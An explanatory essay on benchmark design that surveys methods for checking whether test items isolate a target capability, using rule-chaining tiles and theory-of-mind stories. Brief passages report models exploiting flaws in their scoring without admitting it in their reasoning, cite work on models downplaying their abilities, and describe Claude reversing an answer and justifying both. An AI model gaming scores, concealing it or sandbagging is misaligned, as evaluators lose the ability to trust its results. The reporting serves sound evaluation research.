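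A higher setting doesn't always make an item harder, either. *ArgGYM* (2026), which generates arguments that other arguments can defeat, describes its 15 configurations as increasing "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Its program also rejects candidates that don't contain the kind of reasoning the task is meant to test. The tile generator needs a similar check if its irrelevant rules share words with the chain, because those rules could create a shorter route to the answer.

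### Generators for several levels of reasoning

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to grid puzzles in a benchmark called DRE-Bench. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 36 tasks fall into four levels: attributes such as size and number, spatial changes such as rotation, sequences such as sorting and planning, and concepts from physics.

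For each task, annotators wrote a generator that produces the starting grid and a solver that computes the result. They could then vary one thing, such as how far an object moves, while keeping the rule the same. OpenAI's o1 scored 62%, 59%, 29% and 3% on the four levels, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 58%, 63%, 36% and 1%.

The physics level uses gravity, reflection and expansion, so it tests knowledge as well as the ability to discover a rule, and low scores there are only weak evidence of poor abstract reasoning. The spatial tasks also test more than rule discovery. Claude 3.7 solved 82% of the puzzles in which objects moved up and 95% of those in which they moved down, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. The rule is equally simple in every direction, so the gap probably comes from how the model reads a grid written as text.

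Yang and colleagues say that using code makes their answers 100% correct. Bug-free code guarantees that the answers follow the intended rule, but another rule may also fit the examples. If an object moves two squares to the right in every example and stops at the edge each time, "move two squares" and "move to the edge" both fit, so people still need to solve a sample of the puzzles. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that writing a generator and solver for each task takes a lot of work, which limits how quickly the set can grow.

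### Inventing facts to control knowledge

Because the tile items need no outside knowledge, they can't test whether a system can combine facts from memory. A system asked where a famous singer's wife was born might combine two facts, or it might have read a sentence that mentions the singer and the town together. The second possibility is hard to rule out when the question is about real people.

Researchers can instead invent facts and teach them to a model through further training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first released in 2024 under another title. To illustrate with invented names, a model might be trained on "Tarn's wife is Odile" and "Odile was born in Lisbon", then asked "Where was Tarn's wife born?" No training text stated the answer directly, so a model that answered reliably had to combine the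 facts.

The models could combine two facts when they were allowed to write out their reasoning, which shows that they had learnt each fact. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance if they had learnt the two facts from different documents. They could answer at once if the facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt, and they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

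The last result shows that the models could combine facts without writing out their reasoning, so their failure with two invented facts may have come partly from the artificial way they learnt them. Invented facts protect against false successes but can cause false failures, so a designer who uses them should test each fact separately and include some pairs that combine a real fact with an invented one.

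### Items drafted by language models

A language model can draft items in almost any subject within minutes. The main problem is checking them. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built a system called BenchMaker that works from a written description of the test. By default, GPT-4o mini does both the drafting and the checking:

1. It lists topics, other attributes and ways to make items harder.
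2. It drafts a question, an explanation and an answer, checking each part as it goes and starting again if it finds an error.
3. It produces five candidates, and the program keeps the one whose wording differs most from earlier items.
4. It answers the question several times. The share of replies that disagree with the key becomes the item's difficulty rating.
5. If the most common reply differs from the key, the model compares the two explanations and chooses between them.

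The system then shows the model some of its hardest items and asks for harder ones.

Having the model answer its own questions gave a better estimate of their difficulty than asking it to rate them. In the language-understanding set, the model's direct ratings correlated at only 0.089 with how often other models failed the items, compared with 0.415 for ratings based on its own answers.

Correcting keys can also make a set easier. In mathematics, the two checking steps lowered models' error rate on the hardest items from 54.8% to 43.4%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong keys had been making models look worse than they were. A designer who selects items that models fail will therefore tend to select items with wrong keys.

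The researchers read 80 finished items and found three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing questions, an error rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, flagged five items, but only three of them were among the six that people had found, so checking items with a model is a poor substitute for reading them.

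BenchMaker's best-known result is that 21 models' scores on its language-understanding set correlate at 0.969 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, which is impressive for items that cost half a cent each. This doesn't show that the items isolate a capability, because the models range from phi-2, a small model from 2023, to the far stronger DeepSeek-V3, and many tests would put them in a similar order. Simply asking GPT-4o mini for questions, without the checking steps, gave a correlation of 0.867. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

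*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, a more elaborate system that builds new items from material in existing datasets. A user describes what to test, and a planning stage divides the request into one to three subtasks, finds suitable datasets and decides how many items to take from each. For each source item, a building stage proposes two or three ideas, develops one, reviews the draft, repairs it once if necessary and reviews it again.

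BenchHarness can also use a tested model's mistakes to revise the set. It checks that the answer key was right, compares each mistake with the model's correct answers to similar items, and writes advice for making harder items. It then rebuilds the set and retests the same model.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 sets of 200 items with pictures or sound. Reviewers, assisted by GPT-6.1-Sol, judged 98.2% of the items correct. In a sample of 50 items from each set, 99.6% passed a check that they tested the requested capability. For the six sets that the researchers compared with their source items, models scored between 80% and 100% on the source items and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new ones.

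An item passed if at least one step of a reasonable solution required the requested capability, however many other demands it made, so the 99.6% pass rate doesn't show that the items test one capability at a time. One item shows a German Shepherd and asks how to reassign its herding duties so that the dog still has useful work. The solver must recognise the breed, know that these dogs historically kept flocks within grazing boundaries and work out which reassignment would replace that role. This item suits the user's request for a test that combines recognition, knowledge and reasoning. For a single-capability set, reviewers would need to list every demand each item makes.

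### When the drafting model resembles the tested one

If a model drafts the items, other models from the same family may have an unfair advantage on them. They are more likely to share its factual errors, interpret ambiguous phrases the same way and be familiar with its style. BenchMaker's voting step can't catch an error that the drafting model makes consistently, because the most common reply then matches the wrong answer key.

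Yuan and colleagues give a proof that wrong keys don't affect which of two models comes out ahead. It assumes that both models agree with the wrong keys equally often, which is doubtful if one of them resembles the drafter. Suppose 3.75% of the keys are wrong, the rate in their sample of 80, and two models each get 80% of the sound items right. One shares the drafter's mistakes and matches 60% of the wrong keys, while the other matches 10%. Their scores are

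$$0.9625 \times 0.80 + 0.0375 \times 0.60 = 79.3\%$$

$$0.9625 \times 0.80 + 0.0375 \times 0.10 = 77.4\%$$

The gap of almost two points comes entirely from the wrong keys.

GPT-6.1-Sol built the BenchHarness sets, helped people check the answers, served as one of two automatic judges and then took the tests. It had the highest average on the seven picture sets, 95.4% against 91.9% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. It may be the best model, but the study's design doesn't separate its ability from any advantage it gained from building the sets.

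The refinement step creates the opposite problem for Qwen models. Xiong and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes to make all seven picture sets harder. Qwen3.8-27B then averaged 63.8% on the harder sets, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 78.2%. Some of this gap may exist because the refinement targeted Qwen's weaknesses. Xiong and colleagues could estimate the effect by also refining the sets against DeepSeek's mistakes and checking whether the gap shrinks.

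A designer can measure the advantage of shared authorship by having models from two families draft items to the same specification. Suppose model A scores 84% on items from its own family and 78% on items from B's family, while model B scores 76% on A's items and 79% on its own. The average advantage on items from a model's own family is

$$\frac{(84 - 78) + (79 - 76)}{2} = 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

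Using equal numbers of items from each set would roughly balance this advantage between A and B, but a model from a third family would still lack it.

For rule chaining, the designer can avoid most of the problem by having a program build the chains and compute the answers, and using language models only to rephrase the rules. A person should approve each phrasing before the program uses it, because a small change in wording can reverse a rule. For example, "Every red tile is square" and "A tile is square if it is red" keep the original meaning, but "A tile is square only if it is red" reverses it.

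## Checking that the items require the target operation

Systems may answer an item without using the target operation, even if the item follows its specification and has a correct key. To check for this, a designer can ask experts to judge the items, change the element that the target operation must use, increase the load on the target operation, read the systems' written reasoning, or disable part of a model. Written reasoning is often less trustworthy than the answers to well-made pairs of items.

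### Expert judgement

The easiest check is to ask experts who didn't write the items what each one requires. For the rule-chaining set, the designer could shuffle 100 chaining items with 100 that test reading, recall or arithmetic. Each expert works alone, solves every item without seeing the answer key, and then picks the main capability it requires from a list. The other items are needed because an expert who saw only chaining items could label everything "chaining" and always be right.

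*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) reports a check like this on question sets for ten abilities. Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each labelled 50 questions, five per ability. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for one ability. They saw the answer alongside each question, which may have made the intended solution easier to recognise.

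When two experts label the same items, Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. It works like the Brennan–Prediger kappa but replaces the fixed chance level of $1/k$ with $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is again the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two annotators had labelled items independently, each using every label as often as they actually did. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, two people sorted models' answers to questions about a character's beliefs. They agreed on 95% of the answers and kappa was 0.88, so they would have agreed on about 58% by chance.

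Kappa can be very low even when raters agree on most items. Suppose two experts judge whether each of 100 items needs chaining. Each says yes to 90, and they agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Each expert rejected ten items, but only two items were rejected by both, so their rejections are a poor guide to which items are bad. Brennan–Prediger kappa for the same data is 0.68, which hides how little their rejections overlap.

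Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If two experts choose "chaining" and a third chooses "reading", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item counts as 1/3. The average over all items replaces $P_o$, and the chance level comes from how often all raters together used each label.

High agreement shows that people interpret the items the same way, but it doesn't show how a model answers them. Every expert might label the whale item "deduction" because its statements are laid out like a textbook syllogism, even if every model answers it from memory. The same limit applies to CogEval's expert ratings. Expert judgement is most useful for rejecting items before anyone spends money on running models.

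### Pairs with opposite answers

A better check is to change only the element that the target operation must use, so that the right answer changes. Linguists call two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat", a minimal pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to test items. A *contrast set* is an item together with one or more slightly altered versions, usually with different right answers. For example, changing "forks" to "meatballs" in "We ate spaghetti with forks" makes the last two words describe the spaghetti instead of the eating.

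Here is a pair for rule chaining:

> If a tile is red, it is square. If a tile is square, it is heavy. If a tile is heavy, it is cold. If a tile is damp, it is shiny. If a tile is old, it is shiny. If a tile is old, it is thick. Does it follow that every red tile is cold? (Yes)

> If a tile is red, it is square. If a tile is heavy, it is square. If a tile is heavy, it is cold. If a tile is damp, it is shiny. If a tile is shiny, it is old. If a tile is old, it is thick. Does it follow that every red tile is cold? (No)

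The two items use the same question and vocabulary, and each list has one intact chain and one broken chain. The items differ only in the direction of two rules, so a system that ignores direction will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

Gardner and colleagues altered items from ten datasets, and then-current models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the altered items. On items about phrases like "with forks", a sentence parser scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the altered versions, but it got both versions of an item right in only 17.3% of cases. It almost never changed its analysis when the last words changed, so it was mostly relying on a fixed preference for certain word combinations.

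Altered items may be harder, so the researchers also answered some themselves, excluding any they had written. Their scores dropped by 0.4 to 6.8 points across four datasets. The largest drop was on Quoref, a reading test where the model lost 15.1 points. Harder or less clear items could explain almost half of the model's loss there, but very little of its loss on sentiment analysis, where the researchers lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6.

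For most of the datasets, altering an item took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues recommend making the changes without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the set ends up targeting that model's quirks. They also stress that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that failing one reveals a problem but passing doesn't prove the system has the capability. In the tile pair, for example, a system could go from "red" to "square", notice that two rules lead to "square", and guess that the chain is broken. Longer chains that break at different points would make this trick less useful.

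### Scoring both halves together

If two items with opposite answers count as a pair only when both are answered correctly, a system that always says "yes" gets half of the items right but none of the pairs. A system that flips a coin for each item gets 25% of the pairs. Asking the same question repeatedly also guards against random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) puts the chance of guessing right ten times out of ten at one in ten million, which is the figure for five options. Repetition doesn't expose a system that always picks the same option and happens to be right, but a pair with opposite answers does.

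The pair score needs each system's answers to individual items, because averages don't determine it. If a system gets a share $a$ of the first halves right and a share $b$ of the second halves, then, as *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, the share of pairs with both right lies between

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b).$$

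With 70% on each half, it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

Real systems can come close to giving a fixed answer. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested models on stories in which a character's belief about an object's location is either false or true. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right and 28.5% of the true-belief ones. These scores suggest that it usually assumed the character was mistaken, which its 64% average hides. If each false-belief question had been paired with a true-belief one, o3-mini would have got both right in between 28.0% and 28.5% of the pairs. GPT-4o leaned the other way, with 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

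If every item in a test has the same correct answer, a bias toward that answer can look like ability. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2 models outperformed people at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that the advantage was illusory. The models may have tended to assume that the speaker didn't know.

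As with the ten additions, requiring several correct answers at once makes a fairly reliable system look worse, so it helps to report the score for each half as well.

### Altered theory-of-mind stories

The best-known dispute over paired items concerns theory of mind. In a classic test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. The question is what Sam believes is in the bag. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, took results like this as a sign that language models might have acquired theory of mind.

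Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" so that the label should no longer fool Sam. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as Sam's belief when the bag was transparent, 98% when she couldn't read and 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, because a machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised the simple ones.

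Ullman also corrected a result from an earlier version of the paper, which had reported that GPT-3.5 failed a second question about the transparent bag. An extra space in the prompt seems to have caused the failure. Designers should compare the two halves of a pair character by character.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) added controls in response to criticism. Each of its 40 revised tasks has one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character isn't mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. (In the reversed popcorn story, the bag contains chocolate and the label says "popcorn".) To solve a task, a model must answer all 16 questions correctly, two per story. Coin flipping would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts, and always assuming that the character is wrong would never solve one. Scores fell, but the June 2023 version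 of GPT-4 still solved 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5.

Models may fail on the altered stories for more than one reason. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. On this view, the altered story also requires an ability other than theory of mind. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, propose instead that wrongly inferring a false belief in such a story would indicate explicit training on the usual pattern.

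Newer results make both explanations look incomplete. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used a new story for each of seven of Ullman's changes to test GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. These models handled most of the changes well, including the transparent container with a misleading label. But when someone moved an object between transparent containers, only GPT-5 scored at least half marks, and every model failed when the object was *on* a container instead of *in* it. The models evidently knew what transparency means in one kind of story, so a missing piece of common sense can't fully explain their failures in the other.

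De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difficult stories require picturing the scene. Claude called one of them "a classic false belief task" when summarizing its reasoning, which fits a second explanation, that it was following a familiar pattern. The right answer may also be debatable. In Ullman's version with transparent containers, John comes home and "doesn't know what happened in the room", and a reader could think the question is about what he believes before he looks. However, GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman added that John looks around carefully. The 2026 study used only one story per change, so its results can't separate these explanations. A designer could add a sentence saying that the character sees the object, and have people answer every version, since adults sometimes fail altered stories too.

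### Raising the load on the target

If items require the target operation, requiring more of it should lower accuracy, provided that nothing else changes and the system isn't already perfect. In the rule-chaining set, the chain needed to answer the question can vary from one to five rules while extra rules bring every item's total to ten. One-rule items don't test chaining but provide a baseline. In one- and two-rule items, some of the extra rules must also use words from the question, so that shared words don't give away the chain.

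Suppose a system follows each rule correctly 90% of the time and guesses when it gets lost. Its expected accuracy on a chain of $n$ rules is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^n.$$

The table compares this with four invented systems.

| Rules in the chain | Expected | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 92% | 85% | 99% | 95% |
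| 3 | 86% | 86% | 83% | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 83% | 82% | 84% | 99% | 55% |
| 5 | 80% | 79% | 85% | 99% | 51% |

System A behaves as if it were chaining rules. System B does no worse on five rules than on one, so its accuracy probably doesn't depend on chaining. It may be using a pattern that gives the right answer about 84% of the time. The designer should look for that pattern in the items B gets right and then test it on new pairs.

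System C's scores are also flat, but at the top of the scale. It may chain rules almost perfectly or use a shortcut that works perfectly, and only longer chains or paired items can distinguish the two. System D's scores drop to chance between three and four rules. The system may have reached a real limit, or the longer items may have a fault, such as a reply limit that cuts off the system's working.

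Even A's curve isn't proof, because longer chains also require a system to keep more intermediate results in memory, which could cause the same decline. The designer's measure of load may also be wrong. De Haan and colleagues asked models about beliefs nested two to five deep, such as what one character thought another knew. All the models' errors were at depth three and on the same questions, so a few awkward questions probably mattered more than depth. Writing several items at each level from different templates would help prevent this.

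### Written working and types of error

Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer. This can help designers find faulty items, though it may not be an accurate record of how the system reached its answer. If a system writes "Whales are warm-blooded, as everyone knows", the item can be answered from memory. The reasoning can also show that a system misread a rule or interpreted the question in a reasonable way that the designer hadn't considered.

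But reasoning that looks right is weak evidence that the system used the target operation. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models that exploited flaws in their scoring rarely mentioned this in their reasoning, at least when they could do it without written steps. Some companies also show only a summary of the reasoning. De Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning, so they had to ask the model separately to explain its answers.

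An explanation that a model gives after answering can be even less reliable. In one test story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude, with its reasoning mode switched off, replied that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. When asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and explained the new one just as fluently. At least one of these explanations must be a poor guide to how Claude would answer the next such item.

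A designer can test whether a system's answer depends on its written steps by changing one of them. Suppose a system writes that red tiles are square, square tiles are heavy and heavy tiles are cold. The designer replaces the second step with "square tiles are smooth" and lets the system continue from there. If the answer is still that red tiles are cold, the system may have detected the error, or its answer may not depend on the steps. Trying several kinds of change would help to distinguish these explanations.

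Sorting wrong answers by type works better when the items are designed for it. A yes/no item reveals little about the type of error, but "Which of these must be true of every red tile?" can include one option that a system would reach by stopping partway through the chain of rules and another that it would reach by reading a rule backwards. If most errors fall on those two options, the system is at least using the chain. If errors are spread evenly over all the wrong options, it may be guessing.

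Labels for errors need checking too. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, asks each question with and without the relevant text. It recorded a reasoning failure when a model was wrong both times, which happened in 168 of 3,042 model-item pairs. Many of these answers were right but written differently from the key. One model wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another used a different kind of dash in "2-6". The count fell to 77 after nine items became multiple-choice questions. The listed options may also have made those items easier, so differences in how answers were written may not explain the whole drop.

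### Disabling part of a model

The checks so far examine answers or text that a system produces. With access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, researchers can damage the parts that seem to support one ability and see which benchmarks suffer. Kim, Shim and colleagues used this approach in *Benchmark Profiling*:

1. They chose ten abilities, such as deduction, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each.
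2. For each ability, they estimated how much each weight mattered for answering its questions. The estimate multiplies the weight by the gradient, which describes how quickly the model's error changes as the weight changes.
3. They set the top 1.024% of the weights to zero, counting only weights in the MLP layers. These layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens.
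4. They ran the original and the ten damaged models on ten well-known benchmarks.

They then calculated an Ability Impact Score for each ability and benchmark:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

"Ablated" means after zeroing the weights. A score of 1 means that ablation reduced accuracy to chance, 0 means that accuracy did not change, and a negative score means that accuracy rose.

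The damaged models could still write fluently. In one GSM8K problem, Charisma works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour, and the model must work out how long she walks in five days. The original model correctly answered 200 minutes. A damaged model converted her workday to 480 minutes, counted five minutes of walking for each minute instead of each hour, and answered 12,000. When the researchers zeroed attention weights as well, the model produced endless repeated sums, so they left the attention weights intact.

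These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on LogiQA, the set of logical-reasoning questions:

| Disabled ability | GSM8K | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 |
| Analogy | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| Deduction | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Recall from the text | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 |
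| Common sense and causes | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| Induction | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. GSM8K appears to depend more on stored knowledge than on quantitative reasoning, and LogiQA more on time and common sense than on deduction. The two programming benchmarks had the highest scores, and one of them, MBPP, depended about equally on all ten abilities.

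The general conclusion is plausible and agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found by rating items. The rankings within a benchmark are much less certain. All the GSM8K scores lie between 0.04 and 0.09, and the gap between knowledge and quantitative reasoning is only about two percentage points of accuracy. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Disabling recall from the text lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 73.5%, which gives an AIS of 0.049 by the formula, not the published 0.072. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the formula gives 0.33, but the table lists 0.09. Kim and colleagues also report that disabling some abilities raised LogiQA accuracy by one to two points, but an AIS of −0.010 implies a rise of less than one point, whatever the original accuracy.

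They repeated the analysis on two other models, from Qwen and Mistral, and compared the profiles on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of models averaged 0.64, which they consider broadly consistent because it is above 0.5. That threshold is low, since two profiles would score 0.69 even if one gave all ten abilities equal weight and the other ignored five of them. All three models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model may have a different profile.

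The method also depends on how well each of its own question sets isolates one ability. Every question requires reading English and choosing among four options, so the highest-ranked weights for "deduction" may include many that support reading or choosing. Disabling those weights would lower scores on almost any benchmark. The volunteers' labels don't rule this out, because the volunteers named only the main ability in each question. It would help to compare the results with those from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights, and to check how many of the highest-ranked weights the ten abilities share. The method is circular as a first check, because a designer would need single-capability question sets to judge whether another set tests a single capability.

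### Finer interventions

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, avoid some of these problems by combining interventions with paired items. They gave Qwen2.5-14B matched stories in which a character either sees or misses a change in the world. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads (small units of an attention layer), they recorded the head's output while the model read one story and inserted it while the model read the other. If the answer moved in the predicted direction, that head carried relevant information.

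They also used two kinds of item that involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In the other, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. Largely the same heads mattered for these items as for the belief stories. They then measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model read a belief story. This shifted the model's answers at least as much as adding the equivalent difference from belief stories. Transfer to the Python items was weaker, with a little over a third of the effect of the difference measured on the Python items themselves.

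The false-belief items therefore do seem to require noticing that a record no longer matches the world, but the record needn't be a belief. In people, though, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, so the same item may isolate a narrower ability in people than in this model. Sahin and colleagues studied only two open models, and they leave unresolved whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. A designer who wanted to claim more than "tracks outdated records" would need items that have no equivalent photograph version.

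Outsiders can't access the weights of most leading models, but a designer can still do part of the task for the model and see whether scores rise. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) used a formal planning language to handle reading the story and tracking events for the model. Scores rose substantially, which suggests that the benchmarks had largely been testing those abilities. For the tile items, the designer could add the intermediate conclusion "every red tile is heavy" to the rules. If a system that usually fails then succeeds, it probably had trouble linking the rules. If it still fails, the cause is more likely to be the reading, the answer format or the last step.

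## Checking that other demands do not decide the score

An item's score can depend on the target operation and still be raised by a shortcut or lowered by an extraneous demand. It makes sense to look for shortcuts first, because some fixes for a low score, such as offering answer options, create new shortcuts.

### Withholding part of the item

A *partial-input baseline* is the score a system reaches when the designer withholds information needed for the intended solution. In the rule-chaining set, the designer could delete the rules and ask only "Does it follow that every red tile is cold?" If half the answers are "yes", a system should score about 50%. If it scores 70%, the questions contain clues to the answers, perhaps because some adjectives appear more often in "yes" items.

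The best-known early example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) trained a neural network that was given only the hypotheses. On SNLI, the largest of the paper's ten datasets, the network chose the right label 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The best systems given both sentences scored 89.3%.

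On six of the ten datasets, the network scored higher than it would have by always guessing the most common label, but on the other four it did no better. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from a system that used both sentences (80.6%).

In SNLI, paid workers had read a picture caption and written one hypothesis for each label. A worker who needs a false statement about people playing football might often write that they are asleep. To find such give-away words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ appeared with each label $l$:

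$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{hypotheses containing } w \text{ with label } l}{\text{hypotheses containing } w}$$

If 90 of the 100 hypotheses containing "asleep" were false, a system could label all 100 as false and be right 90% of the time without comparing any of them with its premise. A system shown only the hypotheses can also get a high score by using knowledge of the world, since some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise.

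### Filtering out questions that don't need the picture

MMMU is a set of about 11,500 college-level questions with pictures. One question requires labeling the five stages in a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama-3-70B, which can't process pictures, replied that it did not see the image, then chose the right option by using the usual order of the stages.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used four text-only models to filter out questions that could be answered without the picture. Each model tried every question ten times and had to choose an option even if it responded that the picture was needed. If at least three of the models were right more than five times out of ten, the researchers dropped the question. They drew 1,800 questions from the rest, and experts using GPT-4o raised the number of options from four to ten. The experts also removed 70 questions that had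 little to do with their pictures, which left 1,730.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original test, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. It scored 49.7% on another version that put each question inside a screenshot or photo. Models' average scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than their scores on the original.

Part of that drop comes from the screenshots requiring a system to read text in a picture, not from closing shortcuts. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% with ten options to 14.1% with screenshots, when random choice would have scored 12.4%. A designer who wants to test chemistry should leave the screenshots out. Yue and colleagues estimated how well experts would do on the new versions from the experts' earlier answers, without retesting anyone, so the human figures can't be used to check whether some of the added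 options are ambiguous.

### Training on the test set to find its patterns

Filtering removes questions that current models can already answer without the picture. It doesn't reveal patterns that a model could learn from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for these patterns before they release a benchmark:

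1. Split the test set into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of them.
3. Score it on the fifth part, without pictures or video.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, so that every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Subtract the score the same model had before training.

The subtraction separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test set. The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a small language model. Its score is the average probability it gave to the right option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer was to the correct one.

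| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (space and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require pictures) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

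The two benchmarks with the largest gains consist mostly of questions generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Among CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training, so success without pictures probably comes mainly from general knowledge. Testing without pictures can also miss a learnable pattern if the model isn't trained first. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

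The required answer format nearly distorted the CV-Bench result. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of the option letter that the scoring program required. If the researchers had counted those replies as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, partly because training had taught the model the format. They instead gave such replies the score for a random guess.

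A model can learn these patterns without being trained on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other videos. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without, so most of the apparent progress in understanding space may not have come from the videos.

They then removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions with hand-written filters, such as one that dropped questions about an object whose size was typical of its kind. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the smaller set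 tests a different mix of skills. Rewriting predictable questions would avoid this, though it takes more work.

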